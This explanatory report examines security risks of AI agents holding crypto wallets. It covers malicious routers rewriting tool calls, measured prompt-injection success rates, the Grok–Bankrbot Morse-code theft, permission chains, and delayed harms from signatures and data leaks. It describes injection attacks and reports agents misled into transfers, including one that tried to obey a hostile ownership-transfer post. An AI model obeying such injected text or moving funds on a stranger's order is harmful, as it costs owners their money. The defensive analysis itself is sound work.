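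Research on memory has since moved towards tracking provenance, or where each memory came from. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, cites one 2026 proposal for enforcing rules based on a memory's lineage and another for detecting poisoned memories from the agent's sequence of actions. In the 2025 experiments, ElizaOS kept no record of where its memories came from, and it gave a stranger's claim on Discord the same weight as the owner's instruction.

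### The service between the agent and its model

Most agents send their requests to a model on another company's computers, and many do so through a router, a service that forwards requests to several model companies under one account. Developers use routers to save money, to switch models when one fails, or to reach models that are hard to buy in their country. The router's operator can read everything that passes through and can change the model's answer before returning it. The agent's software treats the changed answer as the model's own and acts on it. Each change affects one exchange, but the operator can make another with every request.

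Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, bought access to 28 routers from online shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), citing the full paper, reports that the researchers ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated environment, executed every tool call that came back and watched for suspicious network connections, file changes and processes. They counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it rewrote a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled.

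One paid router and eight free ones did this. Two of the free routers hid it well enough to pass a short trial. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests, and the other interfered only when the agent ran without human approval on certain kinds of project. The researchers had also planted cloud-computing credentials as bait, and somebody used them after they had passed through 17 of the free routers. One free router used a planted private key to take ether, a loss Crosley puts at under $50.

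The nine routers altered software commands, so the study does not document a redirected payment. However, a router operator could change a transfer's recipient just as easily, and the wallet would then sign the wrong payment even though the model's output was correct. The stolen ether is a case of key theft, not lateral privilege escalation. If the agent's wallet software had kept the key out of the model's traffic, as ElizaOS does, the key would not have reached the router.

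*The Cost of Proxies* (2026) notes that the sample came from grey-market sellers and public lists, so nine bad routers in 428 is not the rate for routers in general, and that one bad router among the 28 paid ones is too few to estimate a rate for paid routers. Requests can also pass through several routers in a row, which makes it hard to tell which operator stole a credential.

Frances, writing for Coinspeaker, reports that more than 20 per cent of the routers showed malicious behaviour or signs of risk, but the categories in the paper's abstract add up to at most 27 routers, or about 6 per cent. He also reproduces a post in which one of the paper's authors wrote that a router had drained $500,000 from a client's wallet. The abstract does not mention that loss, and the post alone is not enough to document it.

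Choosing an honest router offers only partial protection. Liu and colleagues set up their own weakly secured routers and soon received other people's traffic, including 440 coding sessions that exposed 99 credentials. These users had chosen other routers and could not see where those routers sent their requests. In 401 of the sessions, the agent ran tool calls without asking for approval.

The researchers want model companies to sign their answers so that an agent's software can detect changes. They knew of no major company that did so. A signature would not stop a router's operator from reading secrets. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes running the router inside protected hardware that keeps even its operator from reading or altering the traffic.

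### How often injection succeeds in 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest public test, a competition run by the security company Gray Swan in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

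Gray Swan and its partners then built a benchmark with 28 new scenarios, some of which involve unintended financial transactions. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded against that model 0.2 per cent of the time with a single attempt and 2.0 per cent of the time with 15. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1 and 20.0 per cent. Against Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from a company other than Anthropic, attackers succeeded 16.5 per cent of the time within 15 attempts. Anthropic ran these tests and had an interest in the result, although other developers and two government institutes helped to build the benchmark.

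In OpenAI's own tests, attacks hidden in material that an agent reads succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against Sol and 2.94 per cent against Luna, another model in the same family, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. But on Gray Swan's benchmark, Luna did much worse than Sol, with an attack success rate of 43.9 per cent within 15 attempts. A model's success rate therefore depends on the attacks used, and an operator cannot assume it applies to a wallet agent without testing.

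Weaker models remain in use too. *INFUSE* (2026), an independent benchmark that includes some models from 2024, found that an average of 19.6 per cent of attacked runs ended in compromise when a language model judged the results. Simpler mechanical checks gave 15.4 per cent.

### Will better models remove the problem?

There is more reason for optimism than there was a year ago. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8 per cent of single attempts to attack it succeeded, as did 78.6 per cent of attackers who had 200 attempts. In a similar test five months later, Anthropic found that attackers with 200 attempts per scenario broke Opus 5 in one of 14 scenarios. With extra safeguards, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder headlined its article on that result *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based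 prompt injection*, but the article also notes OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved.

A low rate still adds up. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the outcome of one attempt has no bearing on the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

At Opus 5's rate of 0.2 per cent, the formula gives a 3 per cent chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, about 50 per cent in 350 and 86 per cent in 1,000. It assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, and the published figures can be used to check this. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

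| Model | One attempt | Several attempts, measured | Several attempts, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 37.6% |

The formula's predictions are too high every time, and the error is largest for 100 attempts. Successes cluster because some situations are much easier to attack than others. In the computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, an average of 0.54 per cent, but all of them were in one scenario, where the rate was about 7.5 per cent. The average greatly understates the risk for an operator whose agent resembles that scenario and overstates it for operators in the other 13.

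Repeated attempts on very weak models come closer to being independent. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters and estimated a 99.6 per cent chance that it would obey hostile text at least once in ten varied attempts. Resending the same text ten times lowered the estimate to 93.6 per cent.

However, clustering doesn't change the average number of successes. A thousand attempts at an average success rate of 0.2 per cent yield two successes on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. In Gray Swan's competition, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Thousands of agents may read the same text on a blockchain. If they all use the same model, that text may fail against all of them or mislead a large share at once.

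An attacker who learns from failure can also do better than the formula. *IterInject* (2026) compared one fixed attempt with repeated refinement in 248 cases per model. Refinement raised the number of successes from 1 to 86 against GLM-5.1 and from 8 to 237 against DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Attackers outside a laboratory often cannot see how the agent responded, and Anthropic notes that repeated attempts raise the risk of detection. With a wallet agent, however, anyone can see on the blockchain whether it paid.

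The perfect score in the browser test does not rule out successful attacks. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real ones, zero successes would still be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with attackers succeeding in up to about 2.3 per cent of real scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

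Better models make attacks harder, and for some agents that may be enough. They help least when an attack does not depend on the model making a mistake. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a demonstration that an intermediary can rewrite a well-behaved model's answer before the agent's software executes it. Anthropic's injection tests cover hostile text in tool results, so the low attack success rates do not show how Opus 5 would handle a false memory.

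Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how much a successful attack can take. If 0.2 per cent of attempts succeed, an attacker who can take 400 USDC from an agent earns an average of 0.80 USDC per attempt, and profits if an attempt costs less than that. If the agent can spend a million USDC, the average rises to 2,000 USDC per attempt, and the attacker would still average 200 USDC against a model ten times harder to mislead.

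## How one permission leads to another

An agent with a wallet often has other access too. It may read a company's mail, hold a role in a smart contract, or post from an account whose posts trigger actions by other programs. Each of these is a link, meaning that control of one account, key, role or message channel gives influence over another. Links run in one direction. If a service that can spend from a company's wallet accepts orders from the company's X account, anyone who can post from that account can spend from the wallet, but someone with only the wallet's key cannot post on X.

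Links also form chains. A stranger who can influence what an agent posts can also influence the wallet, even though nobody gave strangers access to it. Each link may have looked reasonable to the person who set it up.

| Link | How it works | What an attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| Asset that unlocks rights | A service gives a wallet more powers while it holds a certain token | A token to send to the wallet, or influence over a wallet that already has one |
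| Social account that controls a wallet | A service treats the account's posts as the wallet owner's orders | What the account posts, with or without its password |
| Agent output taken as a command | One agent acts on what another writes | Text that the first agent reads and will repeat |
| Shared keys or servers | Several wallets or tools depend on the same key store, machine or program | Any foothold on the shared part |
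| Standing allowance | A spender may take tokens from other accounts | The spender's key, a flaw in its code or, if it is an agent, the text it reads |
| Administrator role | A contract lets certain addresses create tokens or change its rules | An address with the role, or the list of such addresses |
| Delegation to further agents | An agent passes part of its job and authority to others | Text that the first agent passes on, or one of the delegates |

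The first three require no stolen password or key. A theft from a chatbot's wallet involved all three, and the wallet's history goes back to the year before the theft.

### How a chatbot came to own a wallet

Bankr lets people trade cryptocurrencies by writing orders in plain language. Its agent, Bankrbot, takes orders from X users who tag it in a post. When an X account first interacts with Bankr, the service creates a wallet for it and from then on treats the account's posts as orders from the wallet's owner. Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, replies to almost anyone who asks it something, and its account got a wallet this way.

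On 7 March 2025, a user asked Grok to come up with a name and ticker for a new token to create through Bankr, according to ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok*. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and Bankr launched the token. Users kept asking Grok for names, and the number of tokens grew to 17. Grok's wallet counted as their creator and collected a share of the trading fees. A report from The Block, reposted as Coinglass' *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X*, put the fees at over half a million dollars.

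OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025), an AI-generated summary, describes Grok as exploiting "a loophole" to do this. In ForkLog's account, Grok only answered a question, and another program acted on the answer.

Bankless reports that later on 7 March another user got Grok to send about 4 ether of its fees. Bankr's founder, known as Deployer, then stopped Bankrbot from responding to Grok. He told The Block that Grok "was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet". The change closed the route the user had taken, but Grok's X account still controlled the wallet, which still held a large amount of DRB.

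### The transfer of 4 May 2026

Fourteen months later, someone took three billion DRB in the same way. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) gives the fullest account. An X user sent Grok a post containing a payment instruction in Morse code. Grok decoded it and posted the result in a reply that tagged Bankrbot. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the owner of Grok's wallet and sent the tokens to the user's address on Base, the blockchain Bankr operates on.

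Grok did roughly what the user asked, which was to translate. It had no tool for moving money, and the translation would have been harmless if only people had read it. Bankrbot received a clear order from the account listed in its rules as the wallet's owner. The flaw was the rule that anything Grok published should be trusted as the owner's wishes. Strangers can get Grok to publish a great deal, so this rule gave them some control over the funds. Comparing permission with effect, this was lateral privilege escalation, because a user with permission to obtain a translation received a payment from someone else's wallet.

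CryptoSlate estimates that the tokens were worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000 at the time, and BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* puts them at nearly $174,000. The recipient sold them quickly. MEXC's *X user tricks Grok and Bankrbot into sending $200K using Morse code* (2026), a reposted news story, reports that DRB trades in very small volumes and that its price crashed before recovering. Selling three billion tokens in such a market would probably bring in less than the quoted price, so the higher estimates may overstate what he made.

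#### The membership token

Bankr gives its agent's full powers to wallets that hold a Bankr Club membership token. According to Bankr's support pages, free users have no agent access by default, and membership unlocks it. MEXC reports that Grok's wallet could make only limited transfers without the token, but could make transfers, swaps and other transactions with it.

Accounts differ on how the token got into Grok's wallet. BeInCrypto and MEXC report that the attacker sent it there before sending his message, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) repeats this with the word "reportedly". CryptoSlate writes that he identified a token that was already in the wallet. The Insider, a Russian news site, repeats CryptoSlate's account, so it is not independent evidence. The ledger should show when the token arrived and from which address, though it might not show whether that address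 was the attacker's.

If the wallet already had the membership token, the attacker only found a target with wide powers. If he supplied the token, he bought those powers for a wallet he didn't own, and the service treated the purchase as the owner's. Membership normally signals consent because people buy it for themselves, but a stranger can also send the token unasked. For the token to show the owner's consent, the service would need separate confirmation from the owner before expanding the wallet's rights.

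#### The block that a rewrite dropped

The 2025 block on Grok's replies would have stopped the transfer. Deployer said that an earlier version of Bankr's agent had the block hardcoded to prevent one language model from passing injected text to another, and that his team did not carry it over when they rewrote the agent. Without the block, the old attack could work again with no change to Grok, the wallet or the blockchain.

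Such a block is also weak protection, even while it lasts. It names one account, so it doesn't cover any other chatbot that acquires a wallet by talking to Bankrbot. Because it is part of the agent's own code, a developer who doesn't know its purpose can easily leave it out. A rule that no public reply may move funds unless the owner has enabled that function would have covered Grok without naming it.

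#### How much came back

Deployer said that 80 per cent of the funds had been returned and that Bankr would discuss the remaining 20 per cent with DRB's holders. Some reports describe the unreturned funds as an informal reward for finding the flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, rejected that description. BeInCrypto reports that the group called the transfer theft and said the attacker had offered to return the 80 per cent only after community members obtained his personal details. MEXC reported on the day of the transfer that Grok's wallet had got everything back, as ether and USDC, but that story predates the dispute over the 20 per cent, and later accounts are more specific.

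It is also unclear whose money it was. Bankr says that whoever controls Grok's X account controls the wallet and that nobody at xAI administers it. The token's holders pursued the thief, though most wallet owners would do so themselves after losing $174,000.

#### The controls that followed

Bankr restored its block on Grok's account and made it stronger. It also pointed users to a setting that stops Bankrbot from acting on X replies for a given account, and to settings that limit which IP addresses an API key works from and what the key may do. Other software uses these keys to log in to Bankr.

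BeInCrypto describes these options as newly rolled out, while CryptoSlate writes that they already existed. CryptoSlate is right about at least the read-only keys, which already appear in a copy of Bankr's safety guidance for developers from 8 April 2026. The disagreement matters little for this theft because the order arrived as a public reply, so restrictions on API keys would not obviously have affected it. The switch for X replies would have stopped the theft if anyone had been able to turn it on for Grok.

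Bankr's *Protecting Your Account*, an undated support page, lists further controls that apply to a wallet regardless of how an order arrives. By default, a limit of $500 per transaction and $500 per day is on, and a list of permitted recipients is off. The transfer of 4 May was more than 300 times that limit. Either Bankr introduced the limit after the transfer, the limit did not apply to Grok's wallet, or somebody had raised it.

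### Fourteen more wallets

On 19 May, two weeks after the theft from Grok's wallet, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 Bankr wallets. It promised to reimburse the losses and suspended transactions while it investigated. The Cryptonomist (2026) puts the losses at $150,000, and The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) at $170,000 or more.

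The Merkle presents the breach as a repeat of the earlier attack, in which Bankrbot accepted Grok's output as a command, and credits this explanation to Yu Xian, a founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist. Yu's post of 20 May, which the article reproduces in Chinese, is more careful. He quotes a sentence blaming "the trust layer between automated agents", marks it as Bankrbot's own reply, and adds that the attack seems to have been aimed at Grok and Bankrbot. The reply came from an account that publishes both the company's announcements and the agent's automatic answers. If the agent wrote the sentence, it may have been repeating what people had written about the earlier attack.

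On the ledger, a failure to keep the wallet's key secure would look the same as misplaced trust between agents. The wallet's signature is valid whether a thief signs with a stolen key or Bankrbot signs after misreading a post.

Some of the evidence fits stolen keys better. The Cryptonomist reports that Bankr told victims to stop using the affected wallets at once because the attacker might already have the private key or the seed phrase, a list of words from which software can regenerate the key. Someone who only tricked Bankrbot into making payments would not have learned either. QuillAudits (2026), an auditing company, lists Bankr's $170,000 among the month's losses to compromised keys. According to Bankr's description of its system, Grok's X account controlled only Grok's wallet, so a misleading reply from Grok does not by itself explain how an attacker reached 14 wallets.

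None of this evidence establishes the cause. A company that does not yet know what happened may tell customers to abandon their wallets as a precaution, and QuillAudits may have inferred the cause from the pattern of withdrawals. The Merkle's description of Morse code matches the transfer of 4 May, and its article identifies no post that triggered a payment on 19 May. Such a post would be strong evidence for the trust explanation, since anyone could read the order that Bankrbot obeyed on 4 May. As of 20 May, Bankr had not published the attack path, according to The Cryptonomist.

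It is unclear even who held the keys. After the first theft, Bankr said that it does not hold the keys to users' wallets. But according to Base's documentation, Bankr stores and manages the keys for the wallet service it offers to other people's agents. Bankless describes Grok's wallet as powered by Privy, a company that provides wallets tied to ordinary logins. These statements may refer to different products, or Bankr may mean that Privy keeps the keys on its behalf. The difference matters to customers because it determines which company's failure could expose their wallets.

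### Sharing a key store, a server or an agent

If a custody fault compromised the 14 wallets, they were linked by whatever held their keys. People who have never dealt with each other can have wallets linked this way, and they usually can't tell. An attacker needs only one way into the shared system, which may be an employee's login, a software flaw or a manipulated program with access.

Splitting a key among several machines is meant to remove a single point of failure, but an attacker can still collect the pieces over time. The security company Halborn (2026) describes how an attacker added a machine to the network that jointly controls the vaults of THORChain, a service for exchanging coins between blockchains. After the machine had behaved normally for two days, the attacker used it to exploit a leak, collected enough pieces of a shared key to reconstruct it, and took about $10.7 million.

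Agents can also share a model. Mao and colleagues point out that requiring several agents to sign a large payment protects a treasury only if the agents' judgements are independent. If three of the five keyholders are agents that run on the same model, one text that misleads the model may get all three to sign. Mao and colleagues also cite a flaw in the launch process of Virtuals, a platform for creating agents, that could have affected every agent launched that way.

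In other cases, the shared part is the agent itself. An agent with a wallet tool and a server tool links the two, because whoever steers its choice of tools can use either. x402warden's *Coinbase AgentKit Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a problem with this arrangement in AgentKit, Coinbase's software for building agents with wallets. This account, including the details of Coinbase's response below, comes from the person who reported the problem.

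x402warden reported the problem on 24 February 2026, 13 days after Coinbase launched a product called Agentic Wallets, and published it on 11 April. AgentKit executed whichever tool the model chose, with no built-in step at which a person confirmed the choice. The available tools included transfers, token allowances of practically unlimited size and commands to remote servers over SSH, the usual method for administering a computer from a distance. x402warden adds that the component for x402 payments carried a warning about bypassing confirmation, while the wallet tools had no equivalent.

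According to x402warden, Coinbase confirmed the finding, paid a $2,000 reward and rated it medium severity. x402warden thought the rating was too low because a misled agent could reach servers as well as money.

The published proof supports only part of that claim. In it, a tester uses the user's message to ask an agent on Base's Sepolia test network to send 0.00005 test ether to an address the tester chose. The agent sends it, which shows that the software would execute a transfer without confirmation. The proof doesn't include a server command, or text that reaches the agent through a document or web page. Whether the transfer counts as escalation depends on who can write to the agent. If only the wallet's owner can, the agent followed its owner's instructions, and a medium rating looks defensible. If a company puts the same agent on a public website, any visitor can write in the user's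 place, and the rating looks too low.

A thief who only wants money could still gain more from the agent's server tool than from its wallet tool. A cap on the agent's spending does not limit what it can do on a server. If that server stores another wallet's key, a misled agent could expose funds it had no permission to spend. x402warden did not demonstrate such a case. The risk comes from putting both tools in one agent, and an operator can remove it by using two agents that cannot write to each other.

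### Allowances, roles and delegation

The remaining links predate AI agents, and the losses that show how they work involved stolen keys or faulty contracts. An agent with the same permissions would provide another way to exploit these links.

A standing allowance lets the spender take tokens from every account that granted it. Suppose 200 customers each allow an investment agent to take up to 1,000 USDC. The agent's own wallet may be empty, yet anyone who misleads the agent can take as much as 200,000 USDC if the customers' accounts hold that much. QuillAudits describes a theft of $1.4 million from users of Ekubo, an exchange, in May 2026. A contract in Ekubo's system could collect tokens from users' accounts and accepted requests that came through the exchange's core. The core forwarded outsiders' data without checking it, so an attacker could name a victim and an amount. The attacker made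 85 such withdrawals in one transaction. The victims did not have to do anything that day, because the permission they had given the contract earlier was still in force.

An administrator role can be worth more than any balance because it may include the right to create tokens. The security company BlockSec reports that a thief stole an administrator's key for eBTC, a token meant to follow the price of bitcoin. The thief created about 1,000 eBTC with no bitcoin behind them, nominally worth $76.7 million, and moved some into other services. By accepting eBTC as valuable, those services had exposed themselves to anyone who could create it, even though they had given the administrator no rights over their funds.

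Check Point Research likewise traces a $50 million theft, carried out through role escalation, to a stolen private key. In other cases, the attacker could add himself to the list of people with the role, so he did not need a key. TrustedVolumes, a trading firm, lost $5.87 million in May 2026 partly because anyone could register as a signer of its orders, according to a review of the month's thefts that MEXC (2026) reposted. Halborn's review of the same month describes an attacker who added himself to a list of approved order signers, apparently in the same incident.

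Agents seldom need administrative roles, but a developer may grant one to save time, for example so that an agent can pause a contract when prices move unusually. If a single role holds all of the contract's administrative powers, an agent that can pause the contract can also create tokens or appoint another administrator. The power to appoint is especially dangerous because the new administrator keeps the role after the operator corrects or switches off the agent.

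Delegation extends an agent's authority to others, which may delegate in turn. Software delegated authority this way before language models did. Safe, a widely used type of smart-contract account, lets an owner attach modules, which are separate contracts with permission to move the account's funds. One module was supposed to act only for a delegate the account's owner had named, but it did not check who was calling, so anyone could use the delegate's authority. The module had been in use for three months when an attacker used it to empty 88 accounts of $3.78 million in less than 15 minutes.

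With agents, an attacker can pass the check and still misuse the delegation, as in the earlier example of an invoice agent that forwarded a hostile request to a finance agent. Mao and colleagues cite an experiment called Prompt Infection, in which injected text led each agent that read it to copy it into its own messages, so it spread through a network from a single entry point. The attacker then needs access to only one agent, even one without valuable permissions.

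Some systems also delegate the decision to release a payment. In Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol, a contract holds the client's money until an evaluator agent judges that the work meets the agreed terms. ERC-8183, an Ethereum standard proposed in March 2026, uses the same three roles of client, provider and evaluator. The evaluator has no claim on the money, but its verdict determines who gets it. Mao and colleagues list several ways to corrupt the verdict. A provider could bribe the evaluator or secretly operate it, and someone could control many evaluators to raise the odds that the system picks one of them. They suggest choosing evaluators at random and requiring each one to deposit money that it loses for misconduct.

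### Which links have evidence behind them

Mao and colleagues tried to map such connections systematically. They divided an agent system into layers, such as reasoning, tools, custody, data feeds and settlement. For each ordered pair of layers, they asked whether a compromise of the first could cause harm in the second while bypassing the second layer's defences. This produced 12 "cross-layer attack vectors". For each vector, they list works that support it directly, which they define as providing a confirmed incident, a proof of concept or an experiment. They also list works from which they only derived the idea.

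| Vector | Mechanism | Works listed as direct support | The survey's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to transaction | Injected text triggers a signed transaction | 3 | Among the most immediate risks |
| Tool to reasoning | False data from a tool corrupts a decision | 3 | Among the most immediate risks |
| Tool to transaction | A tool alters a transaction after a sound decision | 3 | Among the most immediate risks |
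| Supply chain to integrity | A tampered plug-in silently alters transactions | 2 | Among the most immediate risks |
| Agent to market | A counterparty exploits a model's biases in negotiation | 2 | Not ranked |
| Data feed to position | Small distortions in a feed add up over time | 2 | Slow and hard to detect |
| Collusion to escrow | Colluding evaluators release money held for a job | 2 | Slow and hard to detect; speculative in one passage |
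| Prompt to key | Injected text overcomes the barrier around a key | 1 | Not ranked |
| Identity to market | Fake identities build up trust and use it to manipulate prices | 1 | Not ranked |
| Negotiation to compliance | Agents split payments to stay below a reporting threshold | 1 | Slow and hard to detect |
| Model to authorisation | A hidden flaw in a trained model defeats a spending check | 1 | Speculative |
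| Regulation to integrity | A gap in regulation makes laundering possible | 1 | Speculative |

Every vector has at least one work in the direct column, but some of these works describe a system rather than an attack on it. Both entries for collusion to escrow, the documentation of Virtuals' protocol and the proposal for ERC-8183, are of this kind. They show that evaluators can release money, and it is reasonable to infer that corrupt evaluators could release it wrongly. The documentation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, also describes a system, and it counts as direct support for two of the tool-related vectors.

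The survey is slightly inconsistent about which vectors are more speculative. One passage lists three, including collusion to escrow, and a later passage lists only two. The number of supporting works does not explain which vectors the survey lists, because prompt to key also has only one direct source and is not listed. That source, a paper by Acharya, supports three of the vectors, so they are less independent than they appear in the table.

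Two coders independently classified the source and target layers of 17 vectors. They agreed well on the pair, with a kappa of 0.87 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). This indicates that the layers are clear enough to apply, but it doesn't measure whether the attacks work.

The vectors also divide the subject differently from the seven links. The prompt-to-transaction vector covers the last step of the 4 May theft but not the membership token or the X account. No vector deals specifically with standing allowances or administrator roles. A developer who checked a system against all 12 vectors could still miss the relations that gave Grok's replies control of a wallet.

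For AI agents, the strongest evidence concerns the three links in that theft, where real tokens moved and the order was public, although the membership token's part in it rests on press reports. The evidence for shared agents is a small test transfer and one researcher's account of the other tools. Users have lost millions through allowances, roles and Safe modules, but in the cases above the attacker used a stolen key or a flaw in a contract. Applying those cases to a misled agent takes few assumptions where the agent's own key has the permission, since the contract would accept its signature just as it accepted the thief's. Applying them to a chain of several agents takes more, because each model might refuse the request, and the experiments on spreading text do not show how often a whole chain of differently built agents would pass it on.

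## What a misused agent can do to funds and data

An attacker's gain depends on the permission he reaches at the end of a chain of links. With permission to pay, he can take money at once. Permission to grant allowances, vote or change a contract's owner may let him take it weeks later. With permission to read or write data, he can harm people who have never dealt with the agent.

| Authority misused | What the ledger shows at first | When the loss comes |
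|---|---|---|
| Making payments | Money leaving the account | At once |
| Trading | An ordinary-looking trade | At once, or gradually over many trades |
| Granting token allowances | A new allowance and an unchanged balance | When the spender collects |
| Changing a contract's owner | A new owner and an unchanged balance | When the new owner uses the role |
| Voting | A vote, or a delegation of votes | After the proposal passes and any waiting period ends |
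| Signing messages | Nothing | When somebody submits the signature |

### Payments and trades

A direct transfer is the easiest harm to notice, because the balance falls as soon as a block includes the transaction. Attackers already try to cause such transfers. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) mentions an agent, AIXBT, that sent an attacker about $100,000 in ether, and attributes the loss to command injection. It also mentions Lobstar Wilde, an agent that tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. That was an accident, but no effective limit stopped a payment 4,500 times too large, so an attacker who misled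 the agent could have taken as much.

A bad trade is harder to recognise, because the account receives something in return. An attacker can create a worthless token and get the agent to buy it from him, or falsify the price information that the agent reads before it trades. The auditing company Zealynx argues in *Agentic DeFi security* that falsifying this information is cheaper than manipulating the price feed that contracts use. That is plausible when the agent relies on social media posts, but Zealynx gives no cost figures.

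Even a small distortion can cause a large loss over time. Mao and colleagues distinguish false data that spoils a single decision from a slow drift in a feed, which can be detected only by monitoring results over days or weeks. Suppose an agent reinvests its whole portfolio 100 times and a slightly false feed costs it 0.5 per cent each time. No single trade looks like a theft, but the agent ends with 0.995<sup>100</sup>, or about 61 per cent, of what it had.

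False news can also lead many agents with similar models to sell the same token together. Mao and colleagues point out that limits on each agent cannot prevent this, because each sale may stay within its agent's limits while the combined sales push the price down. An attacker who expects the fall can profit from it without receiving anything directly from the agents.

### Dormant permissions

An allowance does no damage until the spender uses it. *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* (2022) therefore rates an allowance as low risk while the account holds none of the token, and as high risk once it holds some. A customer's payment of that token into the account is enough to raise the risk, without the owner signing anything.

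*Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* found that 60 per cent of approval transactions on Ethereum granted unlimited allowances, and that 2.9 million of the 4.9 million users who had granted allowances had granted at least one without a limit. Habits may have changed since 2022, but old allowances that nobody has cancelled or used up are still in force.

Exame's *ChatGPT recomenda site falso de criptomoedas* (2026) describes a theft that required little from the wallet's owner. In June 2026, a man who calls himself Alex asked ChatGPT where to exchange a token and followed a link in the answer to a fraudulent site. He signed an unlimited allowance, and within seconds the attacker's contract withdrew about 1.9 million FXRP, which Alex valued at $2.1 million. ChatGPT had no access to his wallet, so this was not a case of agent misuse, but the token's contract would have accepted an agent's signature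 in the same way. The attacker took the tokens at once because the account was full, but would have had a reason to wait if it had been empty.

The harm from a change of ownership can also be delayed. A contract's new owner gains whatever powers the code reserves for that role, which may include withdrawing funds or replacing the code. In a small test described in *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), an agent running Claude Haiku reported that it had tried to obey a post requesting an ownership transfer before a safety filter stopped it. The ledger records ownership changes publicly, so an operator who monitors them may have time to react if the new owner does not act immediately.

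An agent with a vote can help pass a proposal that pays an attacker from the treasury. An organisation that gives an agent voting power but no spending power may therefore wrongly assume that the agent cannot put its money at risk. Zealynx makes this point about Olas Governatooorr, an agent that votes. Votes are usually public, and many organisations wait some days before carrying out a decision, which gives members time to object. A single agent's vote seldom decides the outcome. However, an agent can also delegate its votes to an attacker's address, and that delegation remains in force for later proposals.

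### Signatures that take effect later

An agent can give away authority without making a transaction, because some contracts accept a message signed with an account's key no matter who submits it. Many tokens let an owner grant an allowance this way. The holder of the signed message submits it and pays the fee, and the token's contract records the allowance as though the owner had made the transaction. Some exchanges use signed messages as orders, so an agent can sign an offer to sell 1,000 tokens at a stated price and a buyer can complete the trade later.

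Newer payment systems also depend on such signatures because they save time and fees. Mao and colleagues describe the Machine Payments Protocol, which the payment company Stripe wrote with the blockchain project Tempo. In one mode, an agent locks up a sum and then signs an off-chain voucher for each purchase. In a protocol from the exchange OKX, an intermediary checks the buyer's signed credential and submits the transaction to settle the payment. Alqithami's *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* lists signing requests, along with approvals and transfers, among the actions attackers usually try to trigger by injecting text into on-chain agents.

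Until somebody uses the signature, an owner who checks the account's balances and allowances on the ledger will find nothing unusual. Only a log kept by the wallet or signing service can show that the message exists. Many message formats include an expiry date and a serial number, and the contract rejects a message that has expired or whose number has already been used. An owner who knows about an unwanted message can often cancel it by using up its number, but an agent that signed the message thinking it was a login request has no reason to report that it granted a permission.

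### What an agent can disclose

As of early October 2026, no published case appears to show a misled AI agent leaking data or corrupting a data feed through its blockchain permissions. The risk to data is inferred from ordinary leaks and from attacks on price feeds that involved no misled agent. The evidence for this risk is weaker than the evidence for theft, because agents have lost real money that way.

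To manage money, an agent reads invoices, account histories and plans for future trades. If it reveals that its principal is about to buy a large amount of a rarely traded token, others can buy first and sell to the principal at a higher price. It can also reveal which customer owns an address. As Marino and Juels explain, anyone can see the payments on most blockchains, but the ledger links them to addresses instead of names. Once the owner is known, anyone can look up all of that address's past payments and follow its later ones.

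Permission to read files is sometimes enough to gain control of an agent's money. According to *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026), Fetch.AI's uAgents, a framework for building agents, stores an agent's identity key and wallet key unencrypted in one file. Anyone who can read that file can impersonate the agent and spend its funds. An agent with a tool for reading files might disclose the keys to a stranger, even if its operator never gave it a payment tool.

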